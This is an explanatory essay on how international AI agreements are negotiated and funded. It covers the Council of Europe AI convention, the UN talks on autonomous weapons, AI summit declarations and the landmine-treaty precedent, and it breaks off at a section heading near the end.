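# How international agreements on AI are negotiated, sustained and paid for

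## What international AI agreements are and which ones exist

International agreements on artificial intelligence are commitments between governments about how people may build, sell and use AI systems. Many are joint statements issued at the end of a summit. One is a treaty on human rights and AI, which the Council of Europe (an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union) opened for signature in September 2024. Nearly all of these agreements date from the last few years. The main exception is a set of UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets with little or no human control. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces those talks to a 2013 mandate, and they have not yet produced a binding rule.

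Diplomats negotiate the texts, but companies, campaigners, researchers and foundations spend money to influence what governments sign or to stop them from signing.

### Why governments want agreements

The usual argument for international agreements on AI is that AI crosses borders. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study of the Council of Europe treaty, argues that national rules alone cannot regulate AI effectively because both the markets and the risks are international. A government can regulate developers on its own territory, but it has much less control over a model that a foreign company trains abroad and that someone in a third country uses for a cyberattack. There is some agreement on what the shared risks are. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 policy meeting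 whose participants saw the various international forums converging on similar risks, including biosecurity and disruption of the labour market.

States also fear falling behind. A state that slows its own developers or gives up a type of weapon while its rivals carry on bears all the disadvantages of its restraint, gets only part of the safety, and may end up weaker than before. Restraint can leave it better off if its rivals hold back too, which is the case for an agreement. The EU warned of a race to the bottom in its statement at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. But the fear of falling behind can also lead a state to prefer no agreement, especially if it thinks it is ahead. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes Russia and the United States as leading developers of AI weapons that want fewer limits on building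 them.

A third reason is commercial. Hoxtell cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, the vast majority of them non-binding frameworks. A company that sells the same model in forty countries would generally rather satisfy one set of rules than forty, especially if some of them conflict. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, took up this concern in June 2026, when its leaders committed to replace isolated national rules on children's online safety with a harmonised framework. But companies don't always welcome common rules. When the Council of Europe consulted on a possible treaty in 2021, some respondents, many from the private sector and technical communities, worried that rigid or uniform rules would stifle innovation.

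Governments also have motives that have less to do with danger. Hoxtell's interviews suggest that the Biden administration saw the Council of Europe treaty partly as a tool in its contest with China. Before the UN Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI themselves) first. Tanner and colleagues report that most of the other groups ranked safety first. An "AI agreement" may therefore be largely about access to the technology and only a little about restraint.

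### The legal vocabulary

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states or international organisations under international law. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives four tests: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must have the power to make treaties, international law must govern the agreement, and it must be in writing. An agreement's title does not determine whether it is a treaty, and states have called their treaties conventions, charters, protocols and agreements.

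A political declaration is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. An example is the New Delhi Declaration, which governments adopted at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. Some documents called declarations are legally binding, however. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, whereas the 1992 Rio Declaration only states aspirations. The difference depends on whether the parties meant to bind themselves, which can be hard to establish, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection.

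A framework convention is a treaty that sets general principles and leaves the details to national law or to later treaties, called protocols, with more specific obligations. The standard example is the ozone convention, which set no binding targets for cutting chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, according to the Asian Development Bank's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. States added specific obligations two years later, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The Council of Europe's AI treaty follows the same pattern, at least in its wording. The treaty refers in its preamble to the "framework character" of the convention and allows for further instruments on specific issues (Council of Europe, 2024).

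A state usually becomes bound by a treaty in stages, starting with signature. If the treaty is subject to ratification, signing shows that the state is willing to continue the process but does not bind it to the treaty's terms. Signing does create a modest duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024, and had not ratified it by late October 2026.

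Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory agrees to be bound by a treaty. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind its parties, usually after a set number of ratifications. The AI convention needs five, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026 and no ratification besides the EU's. Even if four more parties had ratified the next day, the convention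 could not have bound anyone before February 2027.

Legal force is only one way to compare agreements. Another is depth: how far an agreement requires states to act differently from how they would have acted anyway. Depth is harder to judge, because it rests on a guess about what a state would have done without the agreement. It also varies from party to party. EU officials knew during the negotiations that compliance with their own AI Act would satisfy the convention, according to Hoxtell, so for the EU the treaty has very little depth. A signatory with no such law might have a good deal to change. (Hoxtell uses "depth" a little differently, for how precise and prescriptive the provisions are. A text can be very precise and still require nothing new.)

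An agreement's breadth is how many states take part, and which ones. The New Delhi Declaration is broad on both counts. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later figure of 91. The Council of Europe convention's signatories include the United States, Japan and Britain, but not China. For AI, which states take part may matter more than how many. The UN's scientific panel reported that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%, so an agreement without those two countries would leave out about nine-tenths of that capacity.

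Finally, a non-state actor is any body that isn't a government, such as a company, campaign, foundation or university. Their access to decisions varies a lot. In the committee that prepared the Council of Europe treaty, they could speak, submit written comments and join working groups, but the member states kept the formal power to decide. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch in July 2026, goes further by seating executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic on the same body as heads of state and government. But it isn't a treaty body, and its stated priority is to bring the 2.2 billion people still offline onto the internet.

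### The main instruments

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Instrument | Date | Participants | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened September 2024 | 21 signatories | Treaty | One ratification (the EU) by late October; not in force |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Mandate of 2013 | 128 parties to an existing weapons treaty | No new rules yet | Talks extended to 2028 |
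| AI summit declarations | Latest February 2026, New Delhi | 91 countries and organisations | Political declaration | Adopted |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | First session July 2026 | 193 UN member states; 40 panel members | Forum and advisory body | Next session May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signed July 2026 | At least 36 signatories | Treaty founding an organisation | Further states signed after the launch |
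| Pax Silica | December 2025 | 24 signatories | Political declaration | First projects seeking partners |
| US-China understandings | 2026 | United States and China | No treaty | Statements after leaders' meetings |

The autonomous weapons talks take place within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury. Its parties decide by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision by formally objecting. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules when the parties met in November 2026. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed, and the compromise left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

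The UN's Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments with companies, academics and civil society, and the UN's Scientific Panel writes reports to inform the Dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue.

The World AI Cooperation Organization began as a Chinese proposal in 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among its founding members. Fudan University (2026) recorded seven more signatures on 31 July, from Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. Georgia has also signed the Council of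 Europe convention.

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, and it has little to do with the safety of AI models.

### Five routes for the money

Funding for an agreement goes to research, unofficial dialogue, advocacy, lobbying, and the budgets of conferences and treaty bodies. These categories overlap somewhat, since a single foundation may pay for a study, a closed meeting and a campaign in the same year.

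Research tends to begin before there is a text to negotiate. Governments, universities and foundations typically pay for it. At this stage, it describes the problem and sets out the options. In June 2021, for instance, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, published a primer for the Council of Europe's process. The preparatory committee built on the primer and its own feasibility study when it set out the possible elements of a treaty that December. Research can also continue during the talks. The UN's Scientific Panel is due to report again before the second Global Dialogue. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies in the first report, saying this would politicise the evidence.

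In unofficial dialogue, which diplomats call Track II, experts from rival states meet without speaking for their governments. Foundations usually pay for the travel and the organisers' time, and governments sometimes help. These meetings are most useful before official negotiations open or while those negotiations are stuck, because participants can try out an idea without committing anyone to it. They rely on discretion, and many closed policy meetings follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, the policy dialogue for which Tanner and colleagues wrote their briefing, uses this rule, though it is not a channel between rivals.

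Advocacy here means public or private work by campaigns and nonprofits to persuade governments. The money generally comes from foundations and individual donors, and sometimes from governments that share the campaign's aim. Advocates can act at almost any stage, from getting a subject onto the agenda to pressing parliaments to ratify. In March 2026, for example, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots held a lunchtime event for delegates during the expert talks in Geneva, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed in its programme. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) was advising states to use the autumn's meetings to protect the draft text from being weakened, declare their support at the General Assembly, and then, at the November conference, back a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. The conference ended without that mandate, and the coalition's executive director criticised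 the result in Geneva.

Companies pay for lobbying out of their own revenue, either directly or through trade association dues. They lobby mainly at two stages, during drafting, when definitions and exemptions can still change, and after negotiations end, when national legislatures decide whether to approve a treaty and how to write it into law. Governments sometimes invite companies to meet with them. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other firms joined the leaders for a working lunch at the French hosts' invitation, and regulation was among the topics.

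Governments provide most of the money for conferences and treaty bodies. The host of a summit normally covers much of its cost. A permanent body needs a steadier income, which may come from assessed contributions (payments that members owe under an agreed scale) or voluntary contributions (payments that the giver may withhold or reserve for a purpose). Spending begins with the talks and continues for as long as any resulting agreement lasts. Under the Council of Europe convention, parties from outside the organisation must help to fund the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of those bound by the treaty, and each agrees its share with the Council's Committee of Ministers. Japan, Canada or the United States would therefore have to contribute if they ratified the convention.

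Governments can also fund projects through a non-binding agreement. After the second Pax Silica summit, in June 2026, the US State Department invited applications for three awards of between $1 million and $50 million. It drew the money from a fund Congress created under the CHIPS Act, a law to support the semiconductor industry. The first project is a system to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports and customs authorities.

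## Where agreements are negotiated and how decisions are taken

When governments choose a forum, they also choose who takes part and how many participants must agree before anything passes. This can limit the result before drafting begins. The clearest case in AI is the talks on autonomous weapons, where most participating states want binding rules but still have no mandate to negotiate them after more than a decade.

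### The autonomous weapons talks up to September 2026

Autonomous weapons first came up in a human rights forum in 2013, when Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to suspend the development, testing and use of these weapons until they had discussed them internationally. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), governments preferred to hold that discussion among arms control officials, and they chose the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The choice was reasonable at the time because the CCW has a separate protocol for each type of weapon, including a pre-emptive ban on lasers designed to blind people. But its parties decide by consensus and have not added a protocol since 2003.

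Consensus is a little weaker than unanimity, because a government can dislike a text and still let it through. Instead of holding a vote, the chair asks whether any state objects and treats silence as agreement. The CCW's parties apply this practice to the agenda, the mandate (the instructions that tell negotiators what to work on), the text and its final adoption. A single state can therefore block a treaty by objecting at any of these stages.

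Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014. Two years later the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any of them could join, and in 2019 it produced eleven guiding principles. These affirmed that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for what the weapons do. The group's mandate then changed gradually. The 2021 mandate, reproduced in United Nations (2022), was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments that disagreed about which to adopt could work on the same draft.

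Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. At its second session in 2024 he put forward a rolling text, a single draft that the chair revises after each round of comments. A rolling text moves delegations from general statements to arguments over particular words. In den Bosch had assembled the draft from states' own proposals, and it had two tiers: prohibitions on autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully, and restrictions on the rest. He told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group had spent 30 formal days on the work over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

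Support for turning the draft into a treaty or something like it grew as the text filled out. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 states called it a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that the number had passed 70 a year later. (Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, so it has a stake in the count.)

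Then, in the last week of the group's mandate, the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, cited a senior diplomat who thought the US position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States also formally approached at least six governments to win support for its view of the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that it wanted an agreement, presumably a weaker one.

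The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Brazil complained the following week that the report had dropped references to the weapons' reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier version had included, and had weakened the language on prohibitions. Austria blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations. The final text was still substantial. For the first time, the group agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon, which the United States singled out as an advance. It also agreed that lawful use requires control and human judgment, and it listed measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Most governments accepted less than they would probably have passed by a vote, and in return the two most reluctant powers accepted the text too, which is the main argument for a consensus rule.

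### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The expert group's report left the next mandate to the Review Conference, a meeting of all the CCW's parties in Geneva in November. Governments arrived with quite different ideas of what the mandate should be.

| Proposal | Timetable | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Draft of a binding protocol |
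| Committee chair (Peru) | 15 days a year in 2027 and 2028 | Draft of a binding protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany | Not reported | An instrument, with legal force left open |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding text |
| Adopted on 21 November | Two years, 2027 and 2028 | An instrument, with legal force left open |

*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the seven-state proposal as an instruction to build on the elements that the expert group had just agreed. The proposal contained no prohibitions of its own. The chair's version kept the aim of a protocol and added a year. Details of the American and European positions come from The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

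Russia told the September meeting that existing law already covers these weapons, that it had seen no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that humans should control them but wants each state to decide how. The United States also holds that existing law provides a framework. It prefers guidelines to a treaty, and it asked for more time, more meetings and specialist subgroups to work out how the law applies in practice. That request could reflect a sincere view of a hard technical subject as well as a wish to delay. Supporters of a treaty answer that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Austria added that without common rules each country would interpret the existing law in its own way.

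China's position is harder to classify. Creutz reports that China has backed a binding treaty in principle, once "conditions are mature", while continuing to develop autonomous weapons. In September it asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day of the conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A Western diplomat had told reporters beforehand that Russia planned to stop the European Union, which attends as an observer, from speaking. Under a consensus rule, procedural disputes like these can use up time just as disputes over a treaty's content can.

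*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and parts of the account rest on corridor talk, but the final wording it gives matches other reports. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the chair's proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon a new version offered a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed able to explain the term, since the CCW is itself a framework convention with protocols under it.

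During the night, the proposal changed from a framework protocol to an ordinary protocol, then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" that might or might not be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

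The treaty's supporters made nearly all the concessions in this account, and their weak position explains much of this. The expert group's mandate was about to run out, and if the conference had ended without a decision, there would have been no group to continue the work. Russia also had something to lose, because it had said it wanted the group to carry on as a place for discussion. But a government that is content with existing law loses less when talks lapse than one that wants new law, so a consensus rule strengthens the side that minds failure least.

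Using the weaker word "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" probably matters less on its own than the overnight dispute suggests. The UN General Assembly also used "elaborate" in 2019 when it set up the committee that later wrote a treaty on cybercrime. But that committee's instructions were to elaborate a convention, while the CCW group's are to elaborate an instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide whether the instrument is binding only after they have drafted it. Russia and the United States can therefore object to the text in 2027 or 2028, and again when the parties choose its legal form.

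The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. According to ABC News, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, praised the outcome but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by 2026 and later hoped that negotiations would at least begin that year, but neither happened.

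A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a majority vote in Geneva could not have imposed one on Russia or the United States. The veto did stop other governments from making rules under the CCW's name. That helps the objectors, because a protocol ratified by a hundred states would set definitions without them and make it more embarrassing to sell or use the weapons it banned. Creutz argues that keeping the subject inside the CCW lets the great powers hold back the majority, and Russia told the September meeting that moving it elsewhere would be counterproductive.

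### Leaving a blocked forum

Governments that cannot get past a veto can move the negotiation to another forum, which is usually called forum shifting. The standard precedent concerns anti-personnel landmines, another weapon that the CCW's parties failed to ban. In May 1996, after negotiations that began the previous year, the parties agreed to restrictions that fell well short of the ban that campaigners and a growing number of governments wanted.

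Canada invited interested governments to Ottawa that October, and any that endorsed a declaration in favour of a ban could participate fully. Fifty did so, and another 24 came as observers. At the end of the meeting, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised many of them by inviting them to return by December 1997 to sign a treaty that had yet to be negotiated. Austria supplied a draft, and the participants negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed.

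The rules mattered most when the United States asked in Oslo for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea. Under a consensus rule, the other governments would have had to grant the exceptions or give up the treaty. The Oslo rules let them refuse and still adopt the treaty, and the United States withdrew. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which entered into force in March 1999.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that six nonprofits founded in 1992, had an unusual role for an arms negotiation. Its representatives attended the Oslo conference as observers who could speak but not vote, and some governments put campaigners on their own delegations. The campaign could therefore see which delegation was asking for which exception while there was still time to organise against it. In the earlier CCW talks, delegates had done much of the bargaining behind closed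 doors.

The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to the treaty. They had spent years building support for a ban, but not enough to get one through the CCW. Sympathetic governments supplied the deadline and the voting rule. Stop Killer Robots has also built a large coalition since 2012 and has many friendly states, but it is still working within the CCW, which the landmine campaign left. The comparison suggests that a campaign needs governments willing to change the rules as well as governments that agree with it. It doesn't prove this, because the weapons also differ. By 1996 landmines were old, cheap and of declining value to many armies, whereas autonomous weapons are new and armies are eager to have them.

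The obvious alternative forum for autonomous weapons is the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote and no state has a veto. Its resolutions do not usually bind anyone, but it can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty. It has voted on the subject several times. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution with 166 votes in favour. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, India, Iran and Israel were among those that abstained. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed another resolution by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States and Israel joined the three earlier opponents in voting against.

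These votes show less support for a treaty than the totals imply. The October resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", so a government could vote for it while preferring voluntary guidelines. It also sent the subject back to the blocked forum. Creutz finds that the earlier resolutions did the same, mostly referring to the expert group's work and adding little beyond some informal consultations. Counts of states that want binding rules are lower. Stop Killer Robots told Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, that 130 states worldwide want them and only about a dozen are opposed. During the conference it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Fewer still seem prepared to leave the CCW to get one.

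In September, several governments gave reasons for keeping the talks in their current forum. Singapore said that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build the weapons were outside it. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but warned against taking the talks elsewhere, because separate processes could deepen the divisions between states. India and South Korea also objected to parallel sets of rules. The landmine treaty is a fair example of the risk, because the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty, which other governments adopted by a vote at the UN in 2017.

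Leaving out the major military powers would probably weaken a treaty on autonomous weapons more than it weakened the ban on landmines. Dozens of countries had laid mines, so a ban could change a lot of behaviour even without the largest armies. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia, Israel and China would require little change from its many members that were not about to deploy such weapons. It would require more from countries like France, Germany and Italy, which have modern arms industries and favour a two-tier approach, but they have been reluctant to give up on including the great powers. Regional treaties are another possibility. Creutz reports that the West African bloc ECOWAS has pushed for one, and that 33 Latin American and Caribbean states have committed to a treaty of some kind.

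The threat to leave can be useful even if nobody carries it out. Belgium warned in October that failure to agree a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, and Panama had suggested cutting the group's meetings to five days a year if it was only going to repeat old discussions. Stop Killer Robots advised states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol. States accepted such a mandate anyway, which must have made the threat less believable. It may become somewhat more believable again if the group is making no progress in 2028.

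### Summits

At a summit, the host usually decides whom to invite and prepares the declaration. No government has a formal veto, because the others can publish the text without its signature. But hosts want many governments to sign, especially prominent ones, so a large power can still weaken a draft by hinting that it won't sign.

Two series of summits on AI began in 2023. One, which has covered AI in general, started at Bletchley Park in England. The other, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), started in The Hague.

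| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement by about 60 countries | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration by 91 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |
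| The Hague (military), February 2023 | Call to action by about 60 countries | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul (military), September 2024 | Blueprint by about 60 countries | Signed | Did not sign |
| A Coruña (military), February 2026 | Declaration by 35 countries | Did not sign | Did not sign |

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments that agreed on little else recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they agreed to keep meeting. The French hosts of the Paris summit widened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries. The United States did not sign the Paris statement, and its vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. Britain also declined to sign, because it thought the statement had too little practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national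 security. Both countries signed the statement in New Delhi. The number of signatories has more than tripled since Bletchley, but signing requires little, which makes signatories easier to attract.

The most specific promises came from companies at the Seoul summit, where 16 AI developers, later joined by four more, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the level they had defined as intolerable.

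Of the 20 companies that had promised to publish frameworks, twelve had done so by late 2025. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in safety-critical industries, and gave them between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Hardly any of the twelve put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified a level of capability at which they would pause development. The scores depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria, and they cover only what the documents say, not whether companies follow them when a release is due. Twelve out of 20 is a mediocre record for a promise that was easy to keep, but it is an improvement, since few companies had such documents before Seoul.

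The military series has lost support from the largest powers. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, signed a 20-point declaration covering human oversight of weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and training. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, attributed the fear of falling behind rivals to a "prisoner's dilemma". The United States and China did not sign, even though the declaration is non-binding and should ease this fear by leaving signatories free to change course. Delegates also mentioned uncertainty about the future of transatlantic alliances, so the text may have been only part of the problem.

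The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is something between a summit and a standing forum. Governments committed to it in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement of 2024, and the General Assembly then established it by resolution. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It held plenaries on four themes: the opportunities of AI, unequal access, safety, and human rights and oversight. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI where every UN member met with non-state actors. It includes smaller countries, many of which had no place at Bletchley. Several participants at the policy meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe welcomed it for that reason, while others found the discussion abstract. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic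 growth.

The Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its one remaining session, in New York, will coincide with a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which governments could extend the Dialogue.

### Whether voluntary texts lead to treaties

People who work on these negotiations disagree about whether voluntary texts prepare the way for treaties or take their place. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes both views in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. Incrementalists think that declarations and guidance can change behaviour, create a shared understanding and provide a basis for later law. Others fear that a modest agreement will use up the political will for a stronger one. Blanchard thinks the "ban or bust" framing hides points on which governments already agree.

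The incremental view has good precedents outside AI. In 1989 governments began a voluntary scheme under which countries could refuse imports of certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides, and in 1998 they made the procedure binding in the Rotterdam Convention. By then exporters and customs officials had learned from the voluntary scheme roughly what a treaty would require of them. The autonomous weapons talks have also made some progress in this way. India told the September meeting that the elements agreed in 2026 build on the eleven principles of 2019 and make them more concrete.

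The Seoul commitments on AI were voluntary, but they gave legislators a format they could copy. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models relies on similar documents. Neither is an international agreement, and no summit declaration on AI has become a treaty. The Council of Europe convention is not an exception, because governments were already negotiating it when the Bletchley summit met.

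There is also some evidence for the fear that voluntary texts replace treaties. The United States has offered non-binding guidelines on autonomous weapons as an alternative to a protocol, and its proposal for five years of talks was meant to produce a non-binding text. Creutz reads the American-led political declaration of 2023 on military AI as a sign that Washington would not accept binding rules. But it is hard to show that a voluntary text displaced a treaty if the reluctant states would have refused the treaty anyway. Russia, for example, would presumably have objected to the word "negotiate" even without the eleven principles.

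Since 2023, small commitments do not seem to have led to larger ones for the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. Both endorsed the military call to action in The Hague, only the United States endorsed the next text, and neither signed the third. A change of American administration in January 2025 accounts for part of this, so three summits are thin evidence for a general rule. They do show that a government can drop out of a voluntary process at any point with almost no consequences.

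The chemicals scheme may have succeeded because countries had to act under it repeatedly and officials could see what worked. The AI summits did not require this, and a declaration that requires no action gives later negotiators little to build on. The CCW's expert group is better placed in this respect, since it has an agreed description of the weapons, a list of measures and two more years of meetings. The United States has also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply existing law to these weapons. These exchanges could establish practices that a protocol would later make binding, though states could also use them as the reason not to have a protocol.

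## How states bargained over the first binding AI treaty

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, asked for a binding treaty before negotiations began. That settled early whether the result would be binding, the question that has held up the autonomous weapons talks. Neither Russia nor China took part, since the Council had expelled Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and China is not a member or an observer. Most of the participating governments were democracies with broadly similar views on human rights, but they disagreed about whose use of AI the treaty should cover and how much it should require.

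### From feasibility study to adoption

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up a preparatory committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The committee's study of December 2020 considered a non-binding text and changes to existing treaties, but favoured a new framework convention. Stoyanova (2025), whose *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* compares the published drafts, gives the study's three reasons: detailed obligations might be premature, states would be more willing to accept general ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The preference for general wording therefore predates the bargaining over the text, and pressure from particular governments explains only part of it.

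A consultation in the spring of 2021 drew about 260 responses. Most supported a binding instrument, but respondents disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly and how strong its monitoring should be.

A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in January 2022 to negotiate the treaty. Every member state had a vote. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists eleven other states that joined as observers: the United States and Canada, five Latin American countries (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and Australia, Israel, Japan and the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. The committee held ten plenary sessions and finished the text in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May.

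### Why the Commission stalled

For most of 2022 the committee made little progress because European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks, according to Hoxtell's interviews with participants. The EU was still writing its AI Act, which the Commission had proposed the year before. If the treaty had settled first on a different definition of AI or different duties, the EU might have had to choose between amending its law and staying out of the treaty. The Commission also needed a formal mandate from the EU's member governments, and the delay lasted until it received one in November 2022. Serious negotiations began the following spring.

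The delay caused friction with other delegations and the committee, but they could hardly continue without the EU, whose 27 countries make up more than half of the Council of Europe's membership. The Commission kept those countries in line by invoking their duty under EU law to cooperate with it.

The Commission benefited from waiting. The European Parliament adopted the AI Act in the same month that the committee finished the treaty, and the treaty shares several of the Act's ideas. For example, it scales duties to the level of risk and encourages governments to let developers test systems under official supervision. It also allows EU countries to keep applying EU rules in their dealings with one another.

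### How the United States gained influence without a vote

The United States could attend, speak and propose wording, but it could not vote. It had influence mainly because the other governments wanted it to sign. They wanted the treaty to reach beyond Europe, and an AI treaty without the country that had most of the leading developers would have looked largely regional. Canada and Japan, also observers, often took the American side, as did Britain, which could vote.

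Political limits at home made the American position more credible. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so the Biden administration could act only within existing law, mostly through executive orders. When its negotiators said they could not sign a treaty that imposed duties on private companies, the other delegations had good reason to believe them. The EU had much less at stake in any one clause, because the AI Act would keep European rules strict whatever the treaty required.

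### Depth against breadth

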